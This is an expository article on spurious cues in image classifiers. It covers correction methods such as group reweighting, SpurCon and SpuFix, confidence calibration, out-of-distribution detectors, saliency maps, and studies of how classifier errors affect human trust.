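Checking first that a photo is the right kind of picture should work well for a keyboard, which looks nothing like a leaf. It would help less with the jacket, because a classifier that recognises neck braces is meant to be given photos of people. The check can also learn incidental cues itself. A classifier that detects birds before another names the species might accept a photo of an empty feeder, since a feeder was the strongest incidental cue for "bird" that Hosseini and colleagues found in the assistant LLaVA.

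Warden also recommends correcting for how common each label is where people use the classifier. If $r_k$ is the share of label $k$ in use divided by its share in training, the corrected probability is

$$p'_k = \frac{r_k\,p_k}{\sum_i r_i\,p_i}.$$

For an animal classifier in the Amazon jungle, $r$ for "penguin" would be zero, so the correction would remove every false "penguin" label. It doesn't help with the feeder in the earlier garden example. Hummingbirds were as common there as in training, so $r$ is 1 and the network's estimate stays at 50%, although the true figure was about 1%. The formula doesn't account for the change in how often feeders appeared without hummingbirds.

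### Giving the exceptions more weight

During training, a developer can give more weight to the photographs in which the cue and the label disagree. This requires a cue label for every photograph as well as the usual label. The two labels divide the photographs into groups, such as braces with a gown neckline and braces without one, and each group gets the same total weight regardless of its size. In 2020, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues introduced a related method that directly trains the classifier to be more accurate on the group where it performs worst.

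In the earlier example, the neckline matched the label in 95% of photographs and the poor brace detector in 80%. When the groups are weighted equally, the neckline matches the label half the time, so its weight in the classifier falls from 2.94 to zero while the brace detector's stays at 1.39. The classifier then gives a jacket that looks like a gown a 20% probability of "neck brace" instead of 83%. Accuracy on the photographs where the neckline doesn't match the label rises from 0% to 80%. Accuracy over all the training photographs falls from 95% to 80%, because the classifier no longer uses the neckline and the brace detector is too weak to make up the loss.

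Another approach retrains only the network's final layer on photographs in which the cue is balanced across labels. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* introduced this approach, based on the finding that networks often detect the core feature but give it too little weight.

Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *SpurCon*, compared both approaches with a new method intended mainly for medical images. To avoid labelling the cue in every image by hand, they labelled only 20 images for each value of the cue, such as "device" and "no device". For each value, they averaged the vectors that a CLIP-type network gave those 20 images, then assigned every other image to the value with the nearest average.

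SpurCon keeps the CLIP-type network fixed and trains a small network that turns its vectors into new ones. For an image $i$, let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity of its new vector to that of image $j$, and let $P_k(i)$ be a set of images with the same diagnosis. The penalty is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{3} \frac{a_k}{|P_k(i)|}\sum_{j \in P_k(i)} \ln\frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{m \neq i} e^{s_{im}/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is a constant and $m$ runs over the other images in the batch. The weight $a_k$ is 4 for images of the same patient in which the cue differs, 2 for images of the same patient in which it doesn't, and 1 for images of other patients. Training therefore works hardest to give similar vectors to two X-rays that differ only in a medical device. A simple classifier then learns the diagnosis from the new vectors.

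The table shows worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. The cue was the background in Waterbirds, a medical device in the X-rays and a ruler in the skin photographs.

| Method | Waterbirds | Collapsed lung on X-rays | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 58.1% (89.0%) | 35.6% (63.9%) | 0.0% (98.2%) |
| Equal group weights | 79.4% (88.6%) | 71.0% (80.0%) | 58.6% (74.8%) |
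| Refitting the last layer | 82.2% (87.2%) | 58.6% (69.3%) | 26.9% (61.2%) |
| SpurCon | 87.1% (94.5%) | 73.0% (80.7%) | 65.0% (80.3%) |

On the X-rays, most of the improvement came from the group weights, and SpurCon added only two points. A high average accuracy can mean little. The uncorrected skin classifier scored 98.2%, but so would a classifier that called every photograph benign, because only 115 of the 6,345 test photographs showed a malignant growth.

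The refitting figures are hard to compare with the others because Nadir and colleagues used a different network for refitting and estimated the cue labels differently. SpurCon also depends on accurate cue labels. When the researchers gave 20% of the hand-labelled examples wrong labels, its worst-group accuracy on skin photographs fell to 58.9%, about the same as with group weights alone.

### Training on photographs where the cue is weak

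ImageNet has no cue labels, so Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, used the 630 spurious features from the survey of all its labels. For a photograph $x$ with label $c$, they calculated

$$\frac{1}{|S(c)|}\sum_{j \in S(c)} \frac{\phi_j(x)-\mu_{jc}}{\sigma_{jc}},$$

where $S(c)$ is the set of spurious features for the label, $\phi_j(x)$ is the strength of feature $j$, and $\mu_{jc}$ and $\sigma_{jc}$ are its mean and standard deviation over the label's photographs. A high value means that the known cues are strong. For "otter", photographs with a lot of water come out high and those of otters on land come out low.

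All 89 networks the researchers tested were less accurate on the ten lowest-ranked test photographs for each label than on the ten highest-ranked, by 10 to 30 percentage points on average. They then retrained the final layer of five networks on the 100 lowest-ranked training photographs for each of the 357 labels with a known cue, which took minutes on one graphics processor. They stopped once the gap was below 5 points, by which time ordinary accuracy had fallen by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random photographs per label did not close the gap.

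The gap can also shrink because accuracy falls on photographs with strong cues, which probably explains some of the lost accuracy. Like the group methods, this test measures missed objects. It doesn't show whether a network stops labeling water "otter" when there is no otter in it.

If the companion object has its own label, a developer can find photographs of an object without its usual companion and doesn't need a separate survey. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, used photographs with several labels each. In one collection, skis appear with a person in 2,209 photographs and without one in only 29. Their first method penalised overlap between the regions the network used for "ski" and for "person". This improved recognition of objects without their companions but sometimes worsened recognition when the companion was present, perhaps because the area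 around the companion also held useful evidence.

Their second method divides the entries of the second-to-last layer into two halves. Photographs of skis with people train both halves, while photographs of skis alone train only one and are given a weight of $\sqrt{2209/29}$, or about 8.7, so the network can still use the person when there is one. ImageNet-1k has no label for bird feeders, so neither method could be applied to them directly.

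Singla and colleagues instead made the surroundings less useful for every label. They turned their survey's core features into masks of the objects and added random noise outside the masks during training. They also penalised the network for being sensitive to pixels there. Accuracy rose by 12 percentage points with noise outside the object and by 0.58 points on ordinary photographs. Because the training used the same kind of noise as the test, some of the 12 points may reflect tolerance of noise rather than attention to the object. The method needs masks for a large part of the training set, which took thousands of crowdsourced judgements to produce and check.

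### Removing a cue from a finished network

Neuhaus and colleagues' correction, SpuFix, needs no retraining. It uses the components from neural PCA, where $\alpha_l(x)$ is the effect of component $l$ on the label's logit. If $S_k$ is the set of components that people have marked as spurious for label $k$, the corrected logit is

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k}\max\{\alpha_l(x),\,0\}.$$

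Suppose a network gives a photo of an empty feeder a 94% probability of "hummingbird", and the feeder component contributes 5.9 to the logit. Subtracting 5.9 divides the odds by about 365, so the probability falls to about 4%. If the component contributes only 2.9, subtracting it lowers the probability to about 46%, which could still be the highest of any class. SpuFix leaves negative contributions in place, so it doesn't help when the absence of a feeder lowers the "hummingbird" logit for a photo of a hummingbird.

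To apply the correction to a second network, the researchers find the combination of its entries that rises and falls most closely with the original component over the label's training photographs, then remove the positive part of that combination. This uses the 322 features already identified, so they don't have to repeat the 13 hours of inspection.

| Network | Training photographs | Spurious score before | Spurious score after | Change in accuracy (points) |
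|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 0.630 | 0.763 | −0.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-1k | 0.803 | 0.819 | 0.0 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet-1k | 0.882 | 0.907 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k | 0.917 | 0.925 | −0.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L | Captioned web images, then ImageNet-1k | 0.912 | 0.914 | 0.0 |

The robust ResNet-50 gained the most by far. Its score on "bookshop" rose from 0.332 to 0.932. Neuhaus and colleagues argue that some of the accuracy it lost should not have counted in the first place, because it came from test photographs whose crop leaves out the object.

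SpuFix closed 36% of the robust network's gap to a perfect score but only 8% of ConvNeXt-L's, so having less room to improve doesn't fully explain the stronger networks' small gains. The components come from the robust network, and the closest match in a different network may capture only part of the same cue.

The scores may also overstate how well SpuFix works, because Neuhaus and colleagues used the same components to find the photographs for Spurious ImageNet. They therefore tested SpuFix on the 30 photographs they had collected without a network. The number of feeder photographs labelled "hummingbird" fell from six to three, and the number of canal photographs labelled "gondola" fell from eight to four. Among the ten photographs of American flags without a flagpole, the number labelled "flagpole" fell from seven to none, and the label's average probability fell from 0.70 to 0.05.

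But none of the seven corrected flag photographs got a correct label. Five became "parachute", one "Windsor tie" and one "bow tie". ImageNet-1k has no label for a flag, so lowering the "flagpole" logit only moved the next-highest label to the top. Parachutes and ties probably ranked next because the classifier treats coloured or striped cloth as evidence for them. For the canals, two of the four changed answers were "palace", which is at least a kind of building.

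With a closed label set, the wrong label can also stay in first place after its probability has fallen sharply. In one canal photograph, the probability of "gondola" fell from 0.99 to 0.10 but was still the highest. SpuFix would work better with a cut-off for low probabilities or with new labels for the cues. Wang and Lu's Evidence Reset also corrects a network after training, but it needs a mask of the cue in each photograph.

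### When nobody has named the cue

SpurCon requires someone to name the cue before labelling the 20 examples, and SpuFix covers only cues that people have already found. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to have a language model find the cues.

In one study, the training set had 576 X-rays showing both a collapsed lung and a chest drain, and 576 showing neither. Group weights can't help here because no X-ray shows one without the other. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break up the X-ray network's output into 12,288 features and kept the 120 that best separated the two diagnoses. Claude Opus 5.5 then rated how spurious each feature was and gave high ratings to 38, including features for drains, heart-monitor leads, printed text and the edges of the image.

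The researchers sorted another set of images by how strongly they showed these features and calculated the average difference between the vectors at the two ends. This gave a direction $v$ that represents the cue. In the simplest version of the method, training then adds a penalty proportional to

$$(w \cdot v)^2,$$

where $w$ is the list of weights in the final layer. The penalty is zero when moving an image's vector along $v$ leaves its score unchanged. The network can still detect the drain, but the final layer stops using it.

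Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, and training on data balanced for drains reached 56.0%. Several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded 56.0% when they used the cues that the language model had picked and covered several directions instead of one. Each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points.

The process was not fully automatic, because the researchers used drain labels to balance the images from which they calculated the directions and to choose the best settings. A hospital that didn't know about the drains couldn't have taken either step. Chest drains are also a well-known problem in this field, so a language model may recognise them more easily than a cue that nobody has written about.

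### How reliance can move to another cue

In the neck brace example, suppose that a hospital pillow appears in exactly the same photographs as the gown's neckline. Training cannot separate the two cues, so each gets half of the neckline's old weight, 1.47 instead of 2.94. If the developer paints over every neckline and trains again, the pillow gets the full 2.94. The classifier then gives every training photograph the same answer as before, and a person without a brace lying on a pillow gets an 83% probability of "neck brace".

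Equal group weights would avoid this particular shift, because balancing the neckline would also balance the pillow, but they would not fully remove a second cue that only sometimes appears with the first. This matters in practice because the survey of ImageNet found an average of almost two spurious features for each affected label. In Wang and Lu's pictures of cars, correcting the background slightly increased the influence of the second object, which is a little direct evidence of a shift.

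A network penalised for using a cue can also learn to represent that cue differently. Fel and colleagues trained a network on bird photos whose backgrounds always matched their labels, and penalised it for relying on the direction that represented the background. When they kept that direction fixed, the network began to represent the background along a new one, which the penalty didn't cover. When they recalculated the direction every 100 training steps, worst-group accuracy reached 93% to 97.7%, depending on the penalty, compared with 51.6% for ordinary training.

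LEACE erases a cue from one layer so that a linear classifier can no longer detect it there. After LEACE erased the background cue, a linear classifier trained on that layer's output could barely detect the background, with an AUC of 0.59. But a more flexible classifier scored above 0.98 on the same output, and linear classifiers could detect the background again two layers later.

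## Whether confidence scores and explanations expose the error

People who use someone else's classifier usually can't retrain or correct it. They see a label with a percentage, and sometimes a saliency map, and have to judge from these whether the label is right.

### What a calibrated percentage means

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example that answers with 60% confidence should be correct 60% of the time. In symbols, for every level of confidence $c$,

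$$P(\text{label is correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c.$$

Calibration describes a whole collection of pictures, so a classifier can be calibrated on one collection and not on another. Suppose a classifier returns "hummingbird" with 90% confidence for 1,000 test photographs, and 900 of them show a hummingbird. It is perfectly calibrated at that confidence level. Five of the other 100 photographs might show empty feeders, which the classifier labeled "hummingbird" with 90% confidence. Those five errors don't affect its calibration, which depends only on how many answers are wrong.

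The earlier garden example had 100,000 pictures, of which about 100 showed a hummingbird and about 3,000 showed a feeder alone. If the same classifier labeled all of these roughly 3,100 pictures "hummingbird" with 90% confidence, it would be right about 3% of the time.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that calibration had become worse in newer networks even as they made fewer errors. The simplest remedy it tested, temperature scaling, was often also the most effective. It divides every logit by the same number $T$ before softmax:

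$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)/T}}{\sum_i e^{f_i(x)/T}}.$$

The developer chooses $T$ using labelled photographs held back from training. A value above 1 lowers the confidence without changing which label scores highest. Suppose photographs of a hummingbird and an empty feeder both get a logit of 9.66 for "hummingbird", and the other 999 logits are 0. The confidence is 94% for both photographs, and setting $T = 1.2$ lowers both to 76%. The held-back photographs come from the same source as the training photographs and include few empty feeders, so the empty feeders have almost no influence on the choice of $T$.

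*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a 2019 comparison that found accuracy and calibration both get worse when a model is given pictures that differ from those it was trained on.

The ten feeder photographs that Neuhaus and colleagues collected without a network give an idea of the percentages a user might see. Their robust network gave "hummingbird" an average probability of 57% across the ten, but ranked it first for only six. The probability must have been below 50% for the other four, so it averaged between about 62% and 95% for the six. A 50% cut-off would therefore have let at least some of the errors through. For ten photographs of canals without gondolas, the average probability of "gondola" was 61%.

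### Detecting unfamiliar pictures

Many researchers have tried to build detectors that flag a picture when it shows none of the listed objects, a task called out-of-distribution detection. The simplest detector flags a picture when the classifier's own confidence is low.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested this detector on ImageNet-O, their collection of 2,000 photographs of unlisted objects. They mixed these with ordinary test photographs for 200 labels and measured how well low confidence picked out the unlisted objects, using the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect detector scores 100% on this measure, and guessing scores about 16.67%, the share of unlisted objects in the mixture. With a ResNet-50, the detector scored 16.2%, slightly below guessing.

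This score is low partly because the collection includes only photographs on which a ResNet-50 was confident. However, networks that played no part in the selection did not do much better. DenseNet-121 scored 16.1%, a large ResNeXt 20.5% and the vision transformer DeiT-base 24.8%.

Some later detectors use the logits directly, because softmax discards their overall level. Max-Logit uses the largest logit, and Energy uses $\ln \sum_i e^{f_i(x)}$. Other detectors measure how far a picture's list of internal numbers, $\phi(x)$, lies from those of the training photographs. The Mahalanobis detector calculates

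$$d(x) = \min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c),$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average list for label $c$ and $\Sigma$ describes how the entries vary around these averages. A difference counts for more if it is in an entry that usually varies little.

*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) compared nine detectors, including plain confidence, on 13 convolutional networks. Its collection has 31,807 photographs from 637 ImageNet-21k classes that do not overlap with ImageNet-1k. The photographs were gathered the same way as those in ImageNet-1k, so differences in style give a detector little help. The table also gives results for OpenImage-O, a collection from another source. The scores are AUCs in percent, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

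| Detector | Unlisted objects, OpenImage-O | Unlisted objects, ImageNet-OOD | Unlisted objects and wrong labels, ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 84.6 | 79.8 | 86.9 |
| Max-Logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 84.1 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 83.1 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 84.8 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 65.9 |

ASH-B beat plain confidence by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but was slightly worse on ImageNet-OOD, where no detector beat plain confidence by as much as one point. Plain confidence did best when the detector also had to flag objects on the classifier's label list that the classifier had mislabelled.

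The newer detectors seem to respond more to changes in how a picture looks than to new objects. In one example, the researchers zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. The classifier still labelled it correctly with 98% confidence, higher than its confidence on 95.3% of the ImageNet-OOD photographs. However, the detector ReAct rated the ostrich more familiar than 99% of those photographs before the zoom and only 61.4% afterwards.

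Detectors still had trouble with difficult photographs in 2026. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) examined 2,597 ImageNet validation photographs that the recent relabelling project had left without a label, and identified 655 that clearly showed something outside the 1,000 labels. One showed a fish called a Denison barb but was officially labelled "electric ray". They tested 21 detectors on eight classifiers, setting each detector to accept 95% of the photographs that did show listed objects. The best combination of detector and classifier still accepted 64.4% of the 655.

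Caption-trained models did worse with detectors that used only the 1,000 ImageNet names, accepting at least 87% of the photographs. Other detectors give these models a list of extra names and flag a picture that matches the extra names too well, much as adding "jacket" would help with the jacket photograph. But every combination of model and detector accepted at least 51% of the photographs.

These photographs are unusually hard. ImageNet's original checkers had accepted all of them, and 358 show a close relative of the labelled object, such as another breed or species. An empty feeder might be easier to flag because it doesn't look like a hummingbird. But feeders are common in the hummingbird training photographs, so a detector that measures distance from those photographs may treat a feeder as familiar. None of the three collections was designed to separate pictures that show only a cue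 from other unfamiliar pictures.

A developer could also train a detector on examples of unfamiliar pictures. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, show that the usual test of such detectors is misleading. It uses new pictures from the same collections as the training examples, so a detector can pass by learning to recognise those collections. When they tested on a collection the detector had never seen, most of the benefit disappeared.

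A detector that was not fitted to any unfamiliar pictures averaged an AUC of 89.13% across 11 ImageNet classifiers. Fitting a simple detector to the classifiers' internal numbers seemed to raise this to 98.91%, but the fitted detector reached only 91.65% on unseen collections. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures with 100 labels, fitting seemed to raise the AUC from 80.84% to 94.51% but actually lowered it to 74.70%. Lee and Kang found no such problem when developers used a separate collection only to choose a single constant.

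The usual benchmarks may also overstate how well detectors work in hospitals. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that detectors perform worse when all the training pictures are of one kind, as in medical imaging or industrial inspection.

### How LIME and Grad-CAM produce a map

A saliency map might reveal a cue that the confidence score does not. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that needs only the classifier's outputs. LIME divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and makes many copies with randomly chosen patches greyed out. It then runs the classifier on every copy and fits a simple formula that predicts the label's probability from which patches are visible.

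Let $z'$ be a list with a 1 for each visible patch and a 0 for each grey one, $z$ the resulting picture and $f(z)$ the label's probability. LIME looks for patch weights $w$ that make

$$\sum_{z} e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}\,\bigl(f(z) - w \cdot z'\bigr)^2$$

small. Here $D(x,z)$ is the difference between the copy and the original picture $x$, and $\sigma$ is a constant, so copies close to the original count most. The method limits how many patches can have a weight and usually displays those with positive weights. If greying out the jacket's collar reliably lowered the probability of "neck brace" by 0.7, the collar would get a weight of about 0.7.

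For a photograph with an acoustic guitar, Inception gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32 and "acoustic guitar" 0.24. LIME's map for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have.

Ribeiro and colleagues note that LIME can't represent every kind of evidence. If a classifier labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", no particular patch is responsible. The red tint that affected the melanoma classifier would probably cause the same difficulty. LIME's formula can also fit badly if the patches interact strongly, although LIME can estimate how well it fits.

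Grad-CAM uses the network's internal numbers instead of altered pictures. For ResNet-50, it usually starts from the final grid of 7 by 7 cells, where $h_j(u)$ is number $j$ in cell $u$. It calculates how much the label's logit would rise if each number rose slightly, then averages these effects over the grid to get a weight $a_j$. The value of the map in cell $u$ is

$$G_k(u) = \max\Bigl\{0,\ \sum_j a_j\,h_j(u)\Bigr\}.$$

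In ResNet-50 the logit is an average over the 49 cells plus a constant, so $a_j$ is $w_{kj}/49$. The map then shows each cell's contribution $c_k(u)$ to the logit, divided by 49, with negative contributions set to zero. A program enlarges the grid to the size of the picture and colours it. In the jacket example, the four collar cells would be bright and the rest dark. Neuhaus and colleagues used Grad-CAM in their survey to map the contribution of a single component instead of the whole logit.

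Each cell of the heatmap covers 32 by 32 pixels, which may be too coarse to separate a collar from the neck above it. A bright cell over the collar also doesn't prove that all the evidence came from the collar, since a cell's values can depend on other parts of the picture.

### The husky and the wolf

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations help people notice a bad classifier. They deliberately trained a bad one on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, in which every wolf was in snow and no husky was. On 60 other photographs, the classifier labelled the animal a wolf if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and a husky otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

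The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers but no explanations. The classifier got eight right, but labelled a husky in snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME maps and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

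| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The maps clearly helped these students identify the cue. The fall in trust is harder to interpret because no group answered the questions twice without seeing maps, and there was no comparison with a sound classifier. Some students might have become more suspicious simply because the researchers asked them again.

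The cue was also easy to find in this test, because snow fills much of a picture and people can recognise it without expert knowledge. Both errors in the set of ten pointed to snow, and 12 students had suspected it before seeing a map.

### When nobody suspects the cue

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a cue that the viewer has no reason to look for. As the cue, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of a single class. The tasks were to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and identify dog breeds.

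To check whether a network relied on the cue, the researchers added it to pictures the network had put in other classes. They counted a network as defective if more than 85% of these pictures moved to the class associated with the cue, and as sound if fewer than 10% did for every cue and class.

They then compared saliency maps from both kinds of network using a measure of visual similarity, where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The table shows the results for the tag on hand X-rays, using four methods of making maps. The "ideal map" highlights only the tag.

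| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag visible: defective network's map and ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag visible: sound network's map and ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| No tag: defective and sound networks' maps | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

When the tag was visible, the defective network's maps highlighted it fairly well. But the sound network's maps also resembled the ideal map, so a viewer could wrongly conclude that the sound network relied on the tag too.

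The last row covers a viewer who sees only pictures without the tag. With Guided Backprop, the two networks' maps looked much alike. The other methods' maps differed more, but someone checking a classifier seldom has an unflawed version to compare it with, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. The methods also had trouble with the blurred background, even in pictures that contained it.

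In the second part of the study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told only one of two groups that the classifier might rely on a spurious cue. Participants saw the classifier's answers either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad produces saliency maps. TCAV measures how much a label depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes. Influence functions identify the training pictures that most affected an answer. The table gives the median ratings.

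| Explanation | Sound, not told | Sound, told | Defective, not told | Defective, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who had not been told about possible cues rated the defective classifier 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one. The explanations made them more cautious, but not enough to reject it. The median rating fell below 3 only among people who had been told about possible cues and used TCAV, which can test a cue only if someone has already named it.

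Adebayo and colleagues did not test LIME or Grad-CAM, so their results don't directly contradict the husky experiment. The results probably differ more because of the cues and the pictures than because of the explanation methods. The students saw a husky in snow with the wrong label and a map that highlighted the snow. Someone who never sees the cue in a picture, or doesn't recognise it as a cue, gets much less help from an explanation.

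A map shows where the evidence is, but the viewer has to work out what that evidence is. If a map for "neck brace" highlights the jacket's collar, which is where a real brace would be, it could look like a good explanation of a correct answer. Someone who looked mainly at the map might then trust the label more. Experts can miss cues in maps too, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the padding around photographs of aeroplanes.

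### Changing the cue

A stronger check is to change the suspected cue and run the classifier again, as researchers did with the copyright tag on photographs of horses. Hendrycks and colleagues show a picture that a classifier labelled "banana" with high confidence. When they changed its colours, the classifier labelled it correctly. If nothing else in the picture changed, this is good evidence that the colours caused the wrong label.

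Removing an object is harder than changing a colour, because something has to fill the gap. A grey patch can mislead a classifier, and cutting out a collar may remove part of the neck. SpuFix, the correction by Neuhaus and colleagues, avoids these problems because it works inside the network. It lowered the average probability of "hummingbird" on the ten feeder photographs from 57% to 13%, and of "gondola" on the ten canal photographs from 61% to 13%.

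Adding a cue to a photograph tests whether the cue can produce the label. Neuhaus and colleagues used an image generator to alter photographs in ways that strengthened the graffiti component of "freight car". The generator added graffiti but no parts of a freight car, and their robust network changed its answer to "freight car". The result is less convincing because the generator was also set to raise the network's confidence in that label, so it may have found unusually effective graffiti.

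Altering one picture establishes the cause of the label only for that picture. Adebayo and colleagues got a more general result by adding the same tag to many pictures and counting how many labels changed. Both tests require someone to suspect a cue first.

### Searching for words that produce a label

*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to search for cues without naming any beforehand. The method needs only the classifier's output probabilities. It starts with a short text, such as "a picture of a random object", which an image generator turns into a picture. The classifier then returns a probability for the label under investigation. One language model suggests how to change the text, based on whether the probability has been rising and how much further it has to rise, and another rewrites the text.

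The program repeats this up to 1,000 times, but stops early if the classifier returns the label for ten pictures in a row. Each repetition takes about 15 seconds on two powerful graphics processors, so a full search for one label takes just over four hours. The program also takes individual words from successful texts, makes a picture from each word alone and keeps the five words with the highest probabilities. Carnemolla and colleagues explain that "dog sled" might respond to huskies, snow or people in winter clothes as well as to the sled.

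The researchers compared these words with keywords from captions of the training photographs for 30 ImageNet labels. For a ResNet-50, the average similarity in meaning was 0.63, compared with 0.03 for random words. The words therefore reflect what the training photographs show, but the comparison doesn't distinguish words for the labelled object from words for incidental cues.

The researchers add another step to look for cues, because a search for the best overall description may average them out. A model that describes images lists five things in each generated picture that gets a high probability, and the program counts which descriptions occur most often. For classifiers trained on Waterbirds, this produced "branch" for land birds and "water" for water birds, which matches the backgrounds the dataset's designers had paired with them. The researchers then used these descriptions to group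 the training pictures and retrained the classifier with more emphasis on the hardest groups, which gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.6%.

That is good evidence that the method can recover a strong background cue. But Waterbirds has only two labels, and the search began with "a picture of a bird", so this test was much easier than finding a small cue among 1,000 labels.

A high probability for a word also doesn't prove that it names a harmful cue. Image generators learn from web pictures too, so one asked for a bird feeder might draw a hummingbird next to it. Someone has to check that the object is missing from the generated picture, and preferably test the classifier on real photographs of the cue alone. UNBOX could give an auditor a list of suspected cues for "neck brace", but the auditor would still have to change the collar in a particular photograph to find out whether it caused the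 label there.

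## How such errors change people's trust

People can tell without an audit that a classifier is wrong when it labels a plain jacket a neck brace. Someone who notices such a mistake may trust the classifier less on other pictures, including some where the classifier is right and the person is wrong. Most experiments on this reaction used other kinds of automated aid. A real case comes from schools that scan their cameras for guns, where people had minutes to decide whether to believe a detector.

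### Mistakes on easy pictures

In two experiments, participants searched for targets with help from an automated aid. The first compared an aid that missed only easy targets with one that missed only difficult ones. The second compared an aid that erred only on difficult trials with one that also erred on easy trials, and varied whether the errors were misses or false alarms. In both experiments, people whose aid had erred on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials, which made their overall performance worse. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

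A mistake on an easy picture can lead people to stop using an aid on difficult ones, where it may still do better than they do. A person who misreads a clear picture would probably do worse on a blurred one, so it is natural to assume the same of a machine. Suppose an aid is right on 80% of difficult pictures and a person working alone is right on 65% (invented figures). Someone who stops using the aid after such a mistake gets 15 fewer right in every 100 difficult pictures.

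After an error caused by an incidental cue, it would make more sense to lose trust selectively than to trust every label less. A user who knows that a classifier labels empty feeders "hummingbird" has a strong reason to doubt that label when a feeder is in view, but much less reason to doubt "koala". The error is still some evidence of a wider problem, since hundreds of ImageNet labels have such cues. Most users see only the wrong label, not its cause, so they can't tell which other pictures to be careful with.

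### Choosing the worse forecaster

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people abandon a statistical model after seeing it make mistakes, even when it predicts better than they do. In the first of their five studies, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how well real students had done compared with their classmates, using details such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same data.

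The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups of about 90. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true result after each. Another saw the model's 15 forecasts and the true results, a third did both, and the fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for all ten of the next students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

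The other studies had 206, 410, 1,036 and 354 participants. In two of them, participants ranked US states instead of making forecasts about students, and in the last study the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts. The model outperformed people in all five studies. But participants who had seen it perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had watched it beat the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

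The model's mistakes were ordinary, such as placing a student too high or too low, so even errors that don't look absurd can reduce people's trust in an algorithm. The target experiments suggest that errors on easy tasks reduce trust more. But neither set of experiments used an image classifier, and participants in the forecasting studies had only a few dollars at stake.

The all-or-nothing choice may also exaggerate how readily people abandon an algorithm in practice. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found in three further studies that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Using an image classifier is usually closer to this than to an all-or-nothing choice, because people can overrule it on individual pictures.

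### When people keep relying on the aid

Mistakes do not always reduce trust. In a simulated search for mines, people received advice from a machine and a human partner, and the machine's rate of false alarms did not affect how much they trusted it. People tend to start with a high opinion of an automated aid, even when they know it is imperfect, and may keep that opinion until they see it fail. Until then they may check its answers too little, which researchers call complacency.

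Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied how people's trust in an aid changes with experience. Their participants supervised a technical system with an aid that identified faults. Some used the aid for longer than others before it failed, and some had already seen it fail once. Failures affected how much people trusted the aid, and how uncritically they followed it, more than correct advice did. A single failure can therefore make people more careful after a long run of correct answers has made them less careful.

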